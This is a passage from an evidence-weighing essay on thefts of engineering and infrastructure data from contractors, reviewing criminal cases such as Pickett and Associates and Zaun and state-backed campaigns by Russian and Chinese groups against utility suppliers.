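Small firms have some security advantages. A four-person air-conditioning company may have only four laptops, an email service and a login to a client's work-order system. It can turn on multi-factor authentication for all of its accounts in an afternoon, whereas a company that has grown through takeovers may not know how many servers it has. A small firm can also rent email and file storage from a large cloud company, which employs more security staff than a small contractor could and installs the updates for those services.

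Cloud services take over some of the work that small firms do badly, such as updating servers, but the firms still have to secure their own accounts. Mitigo reports that firms often leave Microsoft 365 with weak access controls and unmonitored administrator accounts. Account security failed in those thefts, since Zestix needed only stolen passwords to get into the portals.

Large firms suffer breaches too. In August the big American contractor Turner disclosed a breach involving salary information, bank accounts and social security numbers (Bousquin, *Turner discloses data breach of salary info, bank accounts, SSNs*, 2026). The ransomware group Payouts King claims it also accessed engineering documents and military project files, but the group is the only source for that claim.

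In surveys, larger firms report breaches and attacks more often than smaller ones. In the past year, 69 percent of large British businesses noticed a breach or attack, compared with 42 percent of those with up to nine staff. In Wipfli's 2025 survey, American construction firms with revenue of $50 million or more were more likely than smaller ones to report several breaches, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Among the British businesses that noticed an attack, small ones were no more likely than large ones to suffer a harmful outcome.

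This is the best evidence against premise 3, but it is weaker than it looks. Of the affected businesses, 88 percent reported phishing, and a company with 500 inboxes receives more fraudulent emails than one with five. Small firms may also be worse at noticing and reporting attacks, as DSIT and the Home Office suggest, because their monitoring may be less sophisticated. If someone logs in to a portal with a stolen password and only copies the files, a small firm may never find out, because its computers still work and its files are still there.

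Subcontracting to several small firms can also raise an owner's risk, even if each is safer than a large contractor, because more firms hold the sensitive files. Suppose a large contractor has a 3 percent chance of losing the files in a given year and a small firm has a 2 percent chance. If four small firms each hold the files, the chance that at least one loses them that year is almost 8 percent.

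To find out whether a firm's size itself affects its risk of theft, researchers would need to compare the rates of confirmed file thefts, rather than attempted attacks, among firms of different sizes. They could draw a random sample of engineering contractors, have outsiders check which portals require multi-factor authentication and whether the firms' passwords are for sale, and then follow the firms for several years. The outside checks would matter because firms can't report thefts they never notice.

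The most useful comparison would be between small and large firms with the same protection. If a 12-person firm with MFA on its portal loses files no more often than a 900-person firm with MFA, owners should ask contractors about MFA instead of headcount. Headcount is a crude guide to protection, since 43 percent of Britain's smallest businesses require MFA and one in ten of its large ones doesn't. If small firms with MFA still lost files more often, the likely reason would be something MFA can't fix, such as having nobody to notice an intruder.

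## Engineering data stolen from contractors: the record

Until someone runs a study like that, the only evidence that thieves take engineering data from contractors is individual cases. Most of these are unclear because the people who describe a theft have reasons to slant their accounts. The seller of the data wants a high price, the victim wants to keep its clients, and the security company that analyses the breach often sells a product that it claims would have prevented it.

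### Pickett and Associates

In early January 2026, a seller on a dark web forum advertised 892 files, about 139 gigabytes, from the Florida line-design and survey firm Pickett and Associates. The asking price was 6.5 bitcoin, then worth about $585,000. According to the advertisement, the files came from active projects for Tampa Electric, Duke Energy Florida and American Electric Power. By ITPro's figures, those utilities together have about 8.5 million customers.

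The seller described more than 800 of the files as laser scans of power lines and substations, each between 100 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. If that is accurate, the scans total at least 80 gigabytes, well over half of the stolen data. The rest includes aerial photographs, design drawings and vegetation data, still in the original project folders.

The scans are "classified" only in the sense that surveyors have labeled each point, for example as ground or conductor, and the Pickett advertisement lists such layers. Some accounts, including TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm, offer sale of info*, use the word in a way that makes the scans sound like state secrets.

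The substation scans and design drawings could reveal more than the line scans, which mostly show what is visible from outside. But the advertisement doesn't mention single-line diagrams, relay settings or passwords. The "PTC settings" it does mention are probably label definitions for the survey software.

The seller recommended the data for infrastructure analysis, modelling and risk assessment. Hudson Rock, the password-monitoring company that traced the theft, added "physical sabotage planning" to the list of uses, which may be a fair judgement about the substation files.

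Duke Energy told the technology site The Register that it was investigating. Pickett declined to comment, according to TechRadar, and didn't reply to ITPro. The other two utilities did not respond, according to *Cyber-Crook Claims Data Was Stolen From Major Utilities* (Today's General Counsel, 2026), which summarizes The Register's report. The seller offered four sample files as proof. Duke could have compared any samples from its projects with its own copies, but the January reports give no result, and Today's General Counsel noted that nobody had independently confirmed the theft.

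The best outside evidence is Hudson Rock's finding that criminals had a stolen password for Pickett's file-sharing portal. This shows how someone could have got in, but not what they took. The theft is probably real, since the advertisement closely matches the kind of work Pickett does and the stolen password provided a way in. Still, neither Pickett nor any of the three utilities had confirmed any of the files.

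The Pickett case best illustrates the argument, and the firm may well be a small contractor, but none of these accounts gives its number of employees.

### The campaign behind the Pickett sale

Hudson Rock attributes the Pickett theft to Zestix, the access broker who logged in to company portals with old passwords. In *Dozens of Global Companies Hacked via Cloud Credentials from Infostealer Infections*, it links Zestix to a second online name, Sentap, and to data from about 50 organisations.

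According to Hudson Rock, the thefts began when a common infostealer, such as RedLine, Lumma or Vidar, infected an employee's personal or work computer. Zestix then used an old password saved on that computer to log in to a portal without MFA, downloaded whatever the employee could see, and auctioned the files for bitcoin on closed Russian-language forums. Sometimes Zestix sold the login itself.

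The evidence for this account is stronger for some victims than for others. Hudson Rock names a portal for 20 organisations, including Pickett. It lists 30 more as "Additional Confirmed Victims", but says that it found no portal passwords for them and that Zestix may have got in some other way. SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Major Data Breaches Linked to Single Threat Actor* acknowledges this gap but also says that stolen passwords worked roughly 50 times, which is more than Hudson Rock established. Cybersecurity Help's *Threat actor allegedly sells corporate data linked to cloud file-sharing breaches* says that infostealers had definitely collected a portal password in at least 15 cases.

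Even in those cases, a stolen password in a database doesn't prove that Zestix used it, but it is good circumstantial evidence because Zestix was offering files from the same portals.

Hudson Rock also has a commercial interest in this explanation. The company says in its post that its monitoring service would have caught the infected computer at the airline Iberia long before the sale. The explanation may still be right, but a company that looks for stolen passwords is more likely to find them than to find some other way in.

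#### How the seller chose victims

InfraShield, a security company for infrastructure operators, counted 15 engineering companies or engineering datasets among the seller's victims over about a year. It believes that criminals increasingly treat engineering data as valuable in its own right. As evidence, it quotes an interview in which the seller, using the name Sentap, told a blogger that "target selection is entirely driven by financial analysis". Sentap's criteria were the market value of the data, the weakness of the victim's security (weak security makes a break-in cheaper) and the chance of getting caught.

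This is close to the rule that a criminal attacks when *p* × *V* > *C*, and if true, it supports premise 4. But the seller had an interest in sounding shrewd, and the list of victims looks less selective. Besides engineers, it includes a physical therapy practice, a cardiology clinic, several law firms and an accountant with 2.1 gigabytes of client ledgers. The list is easier to explain if Zestix started with the passwords that happened to be in the database and then picked the portals that looked worth opening.

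The number of engineering firms on the list may also reflect the software they use. ShareFile is popular with legal and engineering firms, according to Hudson Rock, so a thief who searches for ShareFile addresses will find engineers without looking for them. If so, a contractor can't count on obscurity for protection, because a thief can come across its portal in a list without ever having heard of the firm.

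It isn't clear how well engineering data sells. The seller wanted $150,000 for 77 gigabytes of Iberia's data, or about $1,900 per gigabyte, and more than twice that rate for Pickett's. Hudson Rock mentions only one item that the seller had marked as sold, which was access to Sekisui House, a Japanese housebuilder.

InfraShield also cites research by another firm, Dark Signal, which is highly confident that the seller works from Iran. InfraShield speculates that the thefts might therefore have a purpose beyond profit. But Hudson Rock thinks the seller is only after money, and someone collecting plans for a government would have little reason to advertise them to strangers.

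#### Railway files from Los Angeles

Another of the seller's listings, if genuine, is more worrying than Pickett's because it exposes dependencies and access points that a passer-by can't see. It offers 238 gigabytes of data on the Los Angeles Metro, which the seller says came from CRRC MA, an American subsidiary of the world's largest train maker. According to Hudson Rock, the files include signalling drawings, wiring diagrams, a list of the remote units that connect equipment to the control system, and the exact coordinates of control rooms and battery rooms.

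Neither Hudson Rock nor InfraShield quotes a response from CRRC or the Metro, so the description is based on the seller's listing and what Hudson Rock saw of it. The portal's address contains the names "ltk" and "lametro" but not CRRC's, so the files may have leaked from another company on the project. When a project has many partners, it can be hard to tell from the stolen files alone which one lost them.

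#### No AI needed

Hudson Rock's account doesn't involve AI at any step. A thief can find portal addresses in a database with an ordinary text search and needs no special skill to log in with a working password. Trevor Hilligoss of the security company SpyCloud told SecurityWeek that anyone can buy or rent the malware ready-made.

So attacking a small contractor had already become much easier before AI played any part. Premise 5 needs evidence that AI makes it easier still, for instance by sorting the downloaded files or running the extortion, and this campaign provides none. Large firms had the same problem. Hudson Rock says passwords from thousands of organisations that use these portals are in circulation, and its examples include Deloitte, Samsung and Walmart.

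### Ransomware at large contractors

Sargent & Lundy, a Chicago design firm, suffered a ransomware attack in October 2022. The firm had designed more than 900 power stations and thousands of miles of power systems, according to Lyngaas's December 2022 CNN article, *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack*. It also works on nuclear security for the US government. Two people familiar with the investigation said the attackers used Black Basta ransomware.

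The best evidence of what they took is a memo to power company executives from the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates warnings in the North American power industry. According to the memo, the stolen data belonged to several utilities and included "model files" and "transmission data", and there was no sign of it on the dark web. That could mean that the thieves received a ransom, kept the files or sold them privately. A spokesperson for Sargent & Lundy said the firm had recovered and had notified law enforcement, but declined to say whether the attackers had tried to extort money.

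The security consultant Patrick Miller told Lyngaas that such firms hold the configurations of relays and programmable controllers. These are among the most sensitive files in a contractor's archive. But Miller was speaking about engineering firms in general, and the memo doesn't say that the thieves took any of these files.

The gap between what the attackers claim and what has been confirmed is much wider for Turner Construction's 2026 breach. The ransomware group Payouts King says it took 27.2 terabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the Pickett seller offered. The group lists contracts and legal records as well as the engineering and military files, and some of the material is reportedly subject to US arms export rules, according to Bisnow's *Turner Construction Hit With Cyberattack, Hackers Claim Leaks Of Military Info, NDAs* (2026).

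Turner Construction's *Notice of Data Event* (2026) confirms that someone had access to certain systems between 2 and 15 July and reached files with personal information. Turner notified more than 13,000 people in four states and told Bisnow that it "does not comment on claims made by criminal organizations". The notice doesn't cover engineering files, because it is meant to tell people that a stranger may have their personal data. Owners therefore can't conclude from it that the drawings Turner holds for them are safe.

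Dodd Group maintains and builds facilities at British military sites. *Russian Lynk group leaks sensitive UK MoD files* (Paganini, 2025) puts its workforce at more than 1,100 and dates an attack on the company to 23 September 2025. The Russian ransomware group Lynx claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data and began to publish files. Resilience Media reported that Dodd confirmed a ransomware incident in which an outsider had temporary access to part of its systems, but hasn't disclosed how the outsider got in.

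The Mail on Sunday found documents about eight air force and navy bases among the published files. Most of what the press described was personal and administrative: names, mobile numbers, vehicle registrations and visitor logs, some of it in documents marked "Official Sensitive". The leak is serious, but it mainly exposed data about people, so it is weak evidence about the market for drawings. Some of the files came from a different contractor, Kier, according to The Insider's *Russian hackers leak documents linked to eight UK military bases*.

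Second-hand reports can present an allegation as fact. The Insider says the Ministry of Defence confirmed the breach, but the ministry's statement says only that it was "actively investigating the claims". BBC's *MoD probes claims Russian hackers stole files on bases* also quotes the statement.

### Ingérop and Zaun

The best-confirmed large theft of engineering data among these cases is the one from Ingérop, a French engineering company. It happened in June 2018 and became public in November, when German and French news organisations reported that attackers had taken more than 65 gigabytes. A company spokeswoman confirmed that the attackers had obtained more than 11,000 files from a dozen projects, according to DW's *Hackers obtain nuclear plant plans* (2018).

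The files stolen from Ingérop included plans showing where cameras would go in a French high-security prison, and documents on a proposed nuclear waste site in Lorraine, tram networks and the Fessenheim nuclear power station. The camera plans are far more sensitive than a scan of a power line. Ingérop pointed out that some of the plans had never been carried out. The attackers also got personal information on more than a thousand Ingérop workers, so the company is much larger than a small contractor.

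Investigators found some of the data on a rented server in Dortmund, which the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported was in a cultural centre. French and German anti-nuclear activists had been criticising Ingérop for its part in the waste project. Their criticism may hint at a political motive, but DW doesn't say who the attackers were or how they got in.

Zaun, a British maker of security fencing, is more like a small contractor, although the reports don't give its headcount. The ransomware group LockBit attacked it on 5 and 6 August 2023. Unusually, the company disclosed the entry point, a Windows 7 computer that ran one of its manufacturing machines. Microsoft had stopped issuing security updates for Windows 7 in January 2020. According to The Stack, it remains unclear how LockBit reached that computer.

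Zaun's security software stopped the attackers from locking its servers, and the company at first believed they hadn't taken any data either. It corrected this when files appeared on the dark web, as Help Net Security's *LockBit leaks sensitive data from maximum security fence manufacturer* (2023) reported. Zaun then said that LockBit might have obtained old emails, orders, drawings and project files, but that it didn't believe these included any secret documents. LockBit had set a ransom deadline of 29 August, according to SC Media, and Zaun apparently didn't pay.

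The attackers got about 10 gigabytes, or 0.74 percent of the data that Zaun stored, according to SecureWorld (2023). The Mirror found that the leak included detailed drawings of the perimeter fence at a Welsh barracks and an equipment order for a communications site of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The size of a theft is a poor guide to its importance, because a set of fence drawings takes up less space than one of Pickett's larger scans.

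Zaun's correction also shows that a victim's statement can be wrong without intent to mislead. In the first days after an attack, a company may know only that its computers still work. A denial made then is weaker evidence than one made after a full investigation.

### Power Quality Engineering: files left in the open

Contractors sometimes expose their data without any break-in. On 6 July 2017, Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found that a server belonging to Power Quality Engineering, a Texas electrical engineering firm, let anyone on the internet download its files. The firm had left open a port that it used to synchronise data between computers. Vickery downloaded 205 gigabytes before the firm closed the port two days later, after UpGuard warned it, according to Help Net Security's *How a port misconfiguration exposed critical infrastructure data*.

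The files included reports by the firm's inspectors on the electrical systems of clients such as Dell, Oracle, Texas Instruments and the City of Austin. According to Threatpost, the documents highlighted potential weak points in the customers' systems, and some drawings showed the location and layout of a secure government area inside a Dell facility. Because inspectors write such reports to identify problems, a thief who stole them wouldn't need an engineer or an AI model to work out which parts were vulnerable.

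No one is known to have misused the files. But the port was open for an unknown time before Vickery found it, so someone could have copied them earlier without the firm knowing. UpGuard, which sells assessments of this kind of risk, says that the firm acted at once. The case supports premises 1 and 3, since a contractor held sensitive data about its clients and left it unprotected. It doesn't support premise 4, because it has little to do with how criminals choose targets.

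### The cases side by side

The table separates the three kinds of evidence for each contractor. "Not reported" means the accounts of the case give no figure or claim.

| Contractor and year | Size | Claimed by attacker | Corroborated by outsiders | Confirmed by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Quality Engineering, 2017 | Not reported | No attacker known | UpGuard downloaded 205 GB, including reports on clients' electrical systems | Closed the port after the warning |
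| Ingérop, 2018 | More than 1,000 staff | Not reported | Investigators found some files on a server in Dortmund | Theft of more than 11,000 files from a dozen projects |
| Sargent & Lundy, 2022 | Large | Not reported | Industry memo: "model files" and "transmission data" from several utilities | An incident, since resolved |
| Zaun, 2023 | Not reported | Published files, set a ransom deadline | The press found fence drawings and orders for military sites | Theft of some data, possibly including drawings |
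| Dodd Group, 2025 | More than 1,100 staff | About 4 TB | The press found documents on eight bases | Temporary access to part of its systems |
| Pickett and Associates, 2026 | Not reported | 892 files (139 GB) on three utilities | Hudson Rock found a stolen portal password; nobody has verified the files | Nothing |
| Turner Construction, 2026 | Largest US general contractor | 27.2 TB, including engineering and military files | Nothing on engineering files | Access to files with personal data |

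Ingérop and Zaun are the only two firms in the table that have said attackers took, or may have taken, project files. Good outside evidence suggests that attackers also took them from Sargent & Lundy. The two most recent cases, which people are most likely to cite in an argument about AI, have the weakest evidence that attackers obtained engineering data.

Four of the seven firms are large, and no headcount has been reported for the other three. Micro-Comm, a small supplier breached during this summer's attacks on American water systems, has confirmed an attack. Apart from that case, the well-known thefts are much stronger evidence that attackers target contractors than that they target small ones.

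The record also has few details on how the thieves got in. Zaun is the only contractor that has explained the entry point. UpGuard saw Power Quality Engineering's open port directly, but the stolen password in the Pickett case is an inference. Nobody has published a method for the other four cases. An owner therefore can't tell from these cases which single safeguard would have prevented most of the thefts.

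### Why small firms may be missing

A theft of engineering data usually becomes public because the victim reports it, the thief advertises it, or an outsider finds the files. Each of these is more likely when the victim is large or newsworthy.

Official breach reports mostly concern personal data. The Indiana Attorney General's *DB Year to Date Report* (2026), a public register of breaches, lists the date of each breach, the date of the notice and the number of people affected, but has no column for drawings. One entry is for Chemical & Industrial Engineering, which sent notices in April 2026 about a June 2025 breach that affected 1,802 people. The entry doesn't show whether the intruder also copied plans. A 12-person firm specializing in protection that lost all its relay settings, but no personal data, might not appear in such a register.

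Thieves' own announcements are selective in a different way. A ransomware group publishes files to pressure a victim or to punish one that refused to pay, so a small firm that pays quickly may never appear on a leak site. A thief who wants to use the files rather than sell them has good reason to keep the theft secret. Journalists look for nuclear plants, prisons and military bases, so the BBC would be unlikely to report the theft of the same number of drawings from a firm that designs rural sewers.

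These filters could hide a large problem. Suppose a region has 1,000 small contractors and 50 large ones, and each year 2 percent of the small firms and 6 percent of the large ones have engineering data stolen. That makes 20 thefts from small firms and three from large ones. If every theft from a large firm becomes public but only one in twenty from small firms does, the public will hear of three large victims and one small one, even though small firms suffered 87 percent of the thefts.

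The same headlines would appear in a region where small firms were nearly safe. If only one small contractor in 1,000 lost data each year, and every theft became public, the count would again be three to one. The known cases fit both situations, so they aren't good evidence for or against the claim that small contractors are the main victims.

Owners may learn of a theft before the public does, but not always quickly. The press reported the Ingérop theft about five months after it happened, and the company said it had already informed the affected customers by then. The industry memo about Sargent & Lundy went out about two months after the attack. Once an owner knows that a password has been stolen, it can change it in an afternoon, but until then the stolen password may still work.

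### Whether anyone has used the files for sabotage

None of the accounts of these seven cases connects the files with a later physical attack. The CNN report on Sargent & Lundy comes closest, because Lyngaas mentions substation attacks in December 2022 to explain why experts worried about stolen schematics. Gunfire damaged Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and tens of thousands of people lost power. On Christmas Day, vandals hit several substations in Washington state. Lyngaas offers no evidence that the attackers had stolen schematics. Two people familiar with the Sargent & Lundy investigation said the breach didn't appear to have affected other companies in the power sector.

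The absence of any reported sabotage using these stolen plans is some evidence that none occurred, because security companies would have publicised such a case to sell their services. But there are only six cases, excluding Power Quality Engineering, where the only known download was by a researcher. Even if one such theft in ten led to sabotage, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in six cases.

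Most of the thieves seem to have wanted money, and a ransomware group gains nothing from a blackout. Sabotage would require the files to reach someone with a different motive. That could take years, but drawings of a substation or a prison stay accurate for a long time, and the Pickett files went on sale only eleven months ago.

Investigators might not recognise a connection between stolen engineering data and a physical attack. Someone who shoots at a transformer usually leaves no record of how they chose it. Unless the police find the data on the attacker's computer, they can't tell whether the attacker studied a stolen laser scan, looked at a satellite image or just drove past the fence.

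## State-backed hackers: contractors as a route in and plans as a target

The thieves who took files from Zaun and Pickett apparently wanted money. A government can spend a year inside a small company that has nothing worth selling, if it does business with a utility. US agencies say that Russia did this to suppliers of the American energy industry from at least March 2016. Their findings are the best evidence for premise 4, that attackers go after small contractors.

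### How Russia used suppliers to reach utilities

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI blamed the Russian government for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in US-CERT's *Russian Government Cyber Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018). The alert divides the victims into staging targets, such as trusted suppliers, and intended targets. US-CERT's October 2017 alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, said the attackers got in through "low security and small networks".

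The attackers appear to have chosen their victims deliberately, and many of the staging targets already did business with the intended targets. *Russian Activity Against Critical Infrastructure* (2018), a briefing by NCCIC, the DHS cybersecurity operations centre, cites vendors, system integrators, suppliers and research partners as examples. The attackers' target lists matched lists, sorted by subject, that industry organisations had published, so a small firm may have attracted attention just by appearing in one. NCCIC also concluded that a person, not a script, was looking through the suppliers' websites.

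The attackers broke into the suppliers' email accounts and wrote to their contacts, who had little reason to be suspicious. They planted code on websites that engineers trusted, to collect visitors' passwords. About half of the known sites were trade publications or information pages about industrial control and infrastructure. The attackers also connected to utilities from the suppliers' own networks. NCCIC advised companies to apply their security checks to traffic from trusted partners too.

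Attackers could break into a supplier long before using it to reach its clients. According to NCCIC, they got into one vendor in early 2016 and did nothing there for more than a year. In 2017 they used that vendor to get into several utilities and IT service providers. They also broke into other vendors, attacked one vendor from another's network and sent fraudulent emails to US utilities.

Every victim had a system that accepted logins from the internet with only a password, according to NCCIC, and the attackers mostly got in with real passwords they had captured. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) would have blocked that method, though a government could have tried another with more effort.

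### What the attackers collected

Some of the information was public. The attackers downloaded a small photo from a company's human resources page. When enlarged, it showed the models and status of control equipment in the background. Whoever posted the photo may not have known what the equipment was, and a review of the company's published maps and documents would have missed the photo. Knowing the models makes it easier to write a convincing email to the engineers who run the equipment. Many of the attackers' emails mentioned control systems, and some included fake CVs for control engineers.

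Once inside a utility's office network, the attackers searched the file servers. They opened documents with names such as "SCADA WIRING DIAGRAM.pdf" (SCADA systems let operators monitor and control equipment over a wide area). According to NCCIC, the stolen data included vendor information, reference documents, layout diagrams and descriptions of how the control systems fit together. The attackers also copied saved settings for connecting to control systems and took screenshots of the displays operators use to run the equipment.

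Most of this engineering data came from the owners' servers. The contractors were mainly a route in, so deleting every old drawing from their archives would have done little to stop this campaign.

### The small firms caught up in it

The US government didn't name the victims, but the Wall Street Journal identified some of them. *America's Electric Grid Has a Vulnerable Back Door* (Smith and Barry, 2019) tells the story of All-Ways Excavating, a 15-person company near Salem, Oregon, that works for utilities and government agencies.

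On 2 March 2017, attackers used the account of an All-Ways employee, Mike Vitello, to email the firm's customers a link to a website the attackers had taken over. More than 300 internet addresses contacted the site that day, up from a handful a day in the previous month. Vitello tried to warn the recipients, but the attackers blocked the message. He couldn't see why Russia would care about an excavation company until a colleague told him that the interest was in the people he knew.

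One recipient, who worked at a small professional-services firm in Corvallis, Oregon, typed in a username and password. By the end of the day the attackers were in the firm's network, where they created a hidden administrator account. In June they started using the network to target at least six energy companies. The firm learned of the intrusion in July, when FBI agents arrived.

Dan Kauffman Excavating, another Oregon firm, was more careful. Its office manager thought a later email from Vitello's account sounded odd and replied that hackers must have sent it. The attackers, still in control of the account, wrote back that Vitello had sent it. The manager then phoned Vitello and learned that the email was fake. Six months later, the attackers got into Kauffman's network anyway and emailed about 2,300 of its contacts.

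The Journal's evidence is stronger for some companies than for others.

| Organisation | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| All-Ways Excavating (15 staff) | Attackers sent emails from an employee's account | The company, and security firms that studied the attack |
| Professional-services firm in Corvallis | Attackers used its network against energy companies | An unpublished DHS report; the owner confirms a hidden intrusion |
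| Dan Kauffman Excavating | Attackers entered its network and emailed its contacts | The company |
| DeVange Construction (20 staff) | Fake job applications to energy companies came from its addresses | Security experts, and emails that the Journal saw; the owner declined to discuss it |
| VAK Construction Engineering Services | An employee fell for an email, but technicians caught it | The company's president |
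| Simkiss Control Systems, England | Attackers accessed "account and control system information" | The DHS report; the company declined to comment |
| Bonneville Power Administration | Employees received the fraudulent emails | Its security chief, who doesn't think the attackers got in |
| PacifiCorp, a utility in several states | Employees received emails from Kauffman's account | The Journal; PacifiCorp says no campaign compromised it |

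The attackers wanted the excavation firms' address books and good name, and the Journal's account gives no sign that they wanted the firms' files. The original argument that small contractors are a route in assumes that they have working access to owners' systems, but All-Ways was useful to the attackers without that access. An owner that cancels every unused contractor login can still be attacked through emails from contractors it trusts.

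The attackers may have picked All-Ways on purpose, but they then reached the Corvallis firm and Kauffman by writing to a list of contacts, without singling them out.

Smith and Barry write of hundreds of contractors and subcontractors but name only about a dozen. NCCIC also counts hundreds of victims, but these include utilities, government bodies and organisations that the attackers targeted without success. The number of small contractors that the attackers broke into is unknown.

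Even so, this evidence is better in one respect than the record of criminal thefts, because investigators followed the attackers from one company to the next and found victims that would never have come forward. Some firms learned of the intrusion only from the government, and others first heard from the Journal that they had been targets.

### How close the attackers came to a blackout

NCCIC said in July 2018 that the attackers had so far gained access but caused no physical impact. That summer, according to Smith and Barry, a DHS official, Jonathan Homer, told utilities that the attackers had the same access as a technician and could have temporarily cut off power. Both statements can be true, because an attacker can gain control of equipment without disrupting it. The attackers reached the control systems through poorly protected "jump boxes", computers that technicians use to connect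 to those systems from the office network. The maintenance firm in the invented project would probably log in through one of these.

Vikram Thakur of the security company Symantec gave the Journal the only figures. He said the attackers targeted at least 60 utilities, some outside the United States, breached about two dozen, and reached the control systems of at least eight. He didn't name the utilities, so the figures are hard to check.

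In March 2022 the United States charged three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over the campaign. The Justice Department's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they and others sent fraudulent emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and organisations. The emails allegedly got them into the business network of Wolf Creek, which runs a nuclear power station in Kansas. The indictment also covers an earlier phase, from 2012 to 2014, in which the group allegedly hid malware in software updates from makers of control systems. Russia has denied targeting critical infrastructure, and the charges remain unproven.

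### Plans taken from suppliers: Telvent and Calpine

In two older cases, attackers took engineering data from a supplier. The first supplier, Telvent, made control software for power grids and pipelines and belonged to the French company Schneider Electric. In September 2012 Telvent told customers that intruders had got past its firewall, installed malware and stolen project files for its main control product, as the security journalist Brian Krebs reported at the time. Such files can contain a customer's configuration. Researchers linked the attackers' tools to a Chinese hacking group. The case shows that attackers value suppliers' files, but Telvent had thousands of employees, so it doesn't show that small suppliers are the weak point.

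Brian Wallace, a researcher at the security company Cylance, discovered the second case while tracking hackers who had taken housing files from a Californian university. He found that they also had passwords and drawings belonging to Calpine, a power producer with 82 plants. The breach began no later than August 2013, according to AP's December 2015 investigation, *US power grid vulnerable to foreign hacks*.

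The stolen files included 71 detailed drawings of networks and power stations from New York to California, according to CBS News' *U.S. power grid vulnerable to foreign hacks, probe finds*, which carries AP's findings. The drawings showed the exact location of devices that communicate with gas turbines and boilers. The attackers also had usernames and passwords for connecting to Calpine's networks remotely. They had left all of this on seven servers that anyone could open without a password.

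The evidence of a link to Iran is technical. Software on the servers was designed to hide that the attackers' internet addresses were in Iran, and the FBI warned energy companies about a group using Iranian addresses. US officials and outside experts either would not or could not say whether the Iranian government was involved, and Iran's UN mission didn't respond to AP.

Calpine's spokesman, Brett Kerr, said that the data came from a contractor, was old (some diagrams dated from 2002) and posed no threat. Some outside experts disagreed, saying that skilled hackers could have found a way to update the passwords. Calpine's argument is convincing for the passwords but less so for the drawings, since an old plan can still be accurate. Kerr wouldn't say whether the plants' operating networks were still configured as they were at the time of the theft, which an outsider would need to know to judge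 the risk.

The only source for the contractor's part in the theft is Calpine, which itself learned of the theft from Cylance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Foreign Hackers Infiltrate US Power Grid* presents the contractor's role as an established first step in the attack, but AP attributes the claim to Kerr at Calpine and doesn't name the contractor or give its size. If Kerr is right, the contractor still had drawings that were 11 years old when the breach began, which fits the long retention periods that engineering associations recommend.

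### Volt Typhoon and the maps of a small utility

Sometimes the owner is an easy enough target that the attacker doesn't need a contractor. In November 2023, the FBI warned Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which supplies two towns in Massachusetts, that someone might be in its network. CyberInsider reports that the intruders had been there since February. They belonged to Volt Typhoon, which US authorities consider a Chinese state group.

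The attackers came in through a firewall flaw that had been known for a year, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of an article in the trade publication of that name. Littleton is a small owner with the kind of weaknesses people usually attribute to contractors, but it had the most important safeguard in place. The utility had separated its office IT from its OT, which kept the attackers out of the control systems.

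Dragos, the industrial security company that helped remove the intruders, says they were there to collect data on the utility's OT. The company has also reported that Volt Typhoon looks for mapping data on electricity grids. Dragos published the Littleton case study to promote its monitoring service, but the FBI's warning came first and supports the basic facts.

The hackers' interest in maps counts against the sceptics' argument that route data is harmless because anyone can see a power line. China can find pylons in Massachusetts by satellite, so if its hackers take a utility's maps, they may want what a satellite can't show, such as underground cables or which customers depend on which line. A surveyor that matches its scans to the owner's asset records, as Western Power requires, holds some of the same information. Nothing in the accounts of Littleton suggests that the attackers got this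 information from a surveyor.

Dragos described a newer group, Azurite, in its annual review in early 2026. Azurite takes network diagrams, alarm data and information about industrial processes from the workstations that engineers use to program controllers. It overlaps with Flax Typhoon, another group that US authorities link to China. These workstations usually belong to the site's owner, but contractors can also program controllers from their own laptops, which they take off site every evening.

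### The Chinese platforms seized in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the US government seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms. QScan searches the internet for systems with known flaws and can attack them, while QTRouter hides where an attack comes from. The Justice Department (2026) says QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a company in Nanjing, made both. China denies the accusations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

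The fullest account is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and CNMF, a US military cyber unit. In May 2024 QTFY scanned US power and telecommunications companies and used a flaw in a common security gateway to take data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including US defence contractors. It later attacked three Department of Energy laboratories, failed to get into a US power company and targeted a water district.

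Contractors were therefore among the victims, but the advisory's timeline does not give their size or the kind of data the group stole. Defence contractors range from ten-person machine shops to giant arms manufacturers. The case is good evidence that Chinese hackers are interested in infrastructure companies and their suppliers, but it provides little evidence that they are looking for drawings.

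Unlike the Russian attackers, QTFY also found many of its victims by automated scanning. On one day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million scanning and testing tasks, about 23 a second. The Russian group's research on suppliers took people's time, so a firm with no useful clients was probably safe from it. A scanner can find any firm with an outdated gateway, and the attackers can check who its clients are afterwards.

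### Why governments take engineering data

The most alarming explanation is that the hackers were preparing for sabotage. Robert Silvers, a former DHS official, told the Journal that Russia had prepared the battlefield "without pulling the trigger". The Justice Department alleges in its charges that access to control systems would have let Russia cause damage at a time of its choosing. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) describes the Littleton intrusion as part of a Chinese effort to get into position inside US infrastructure before a conflict.

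Others see the campaigns as ordinary spying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of U.S. energy and other critical infrastructure sectors* (2018) classes the Russian campaign as espionage. Black Lotus Labs, a research team that tracked QTFY for years and helped the US authorities, told Cybersecurity Dive that it saw "a classic espionage campaign" with no destructive components. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Group QTFY Uses Custom-Built Platforms to Target US Infrastructure*, the US advisory doesn't state QTFY's aims, but espionage is likely.

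Spying can be commercial, meant to help a country's own companies, or routine, where an agency collects whatever it can reach in case someone wants it later. The kind of spying varies by case.

| Case | Evidence for preparing sabotage | Evidence for spying |
|---|---|---|
| Telvent, 2012 | Project files can show how a customer's system runs | The same files would help a competitor copy the product |
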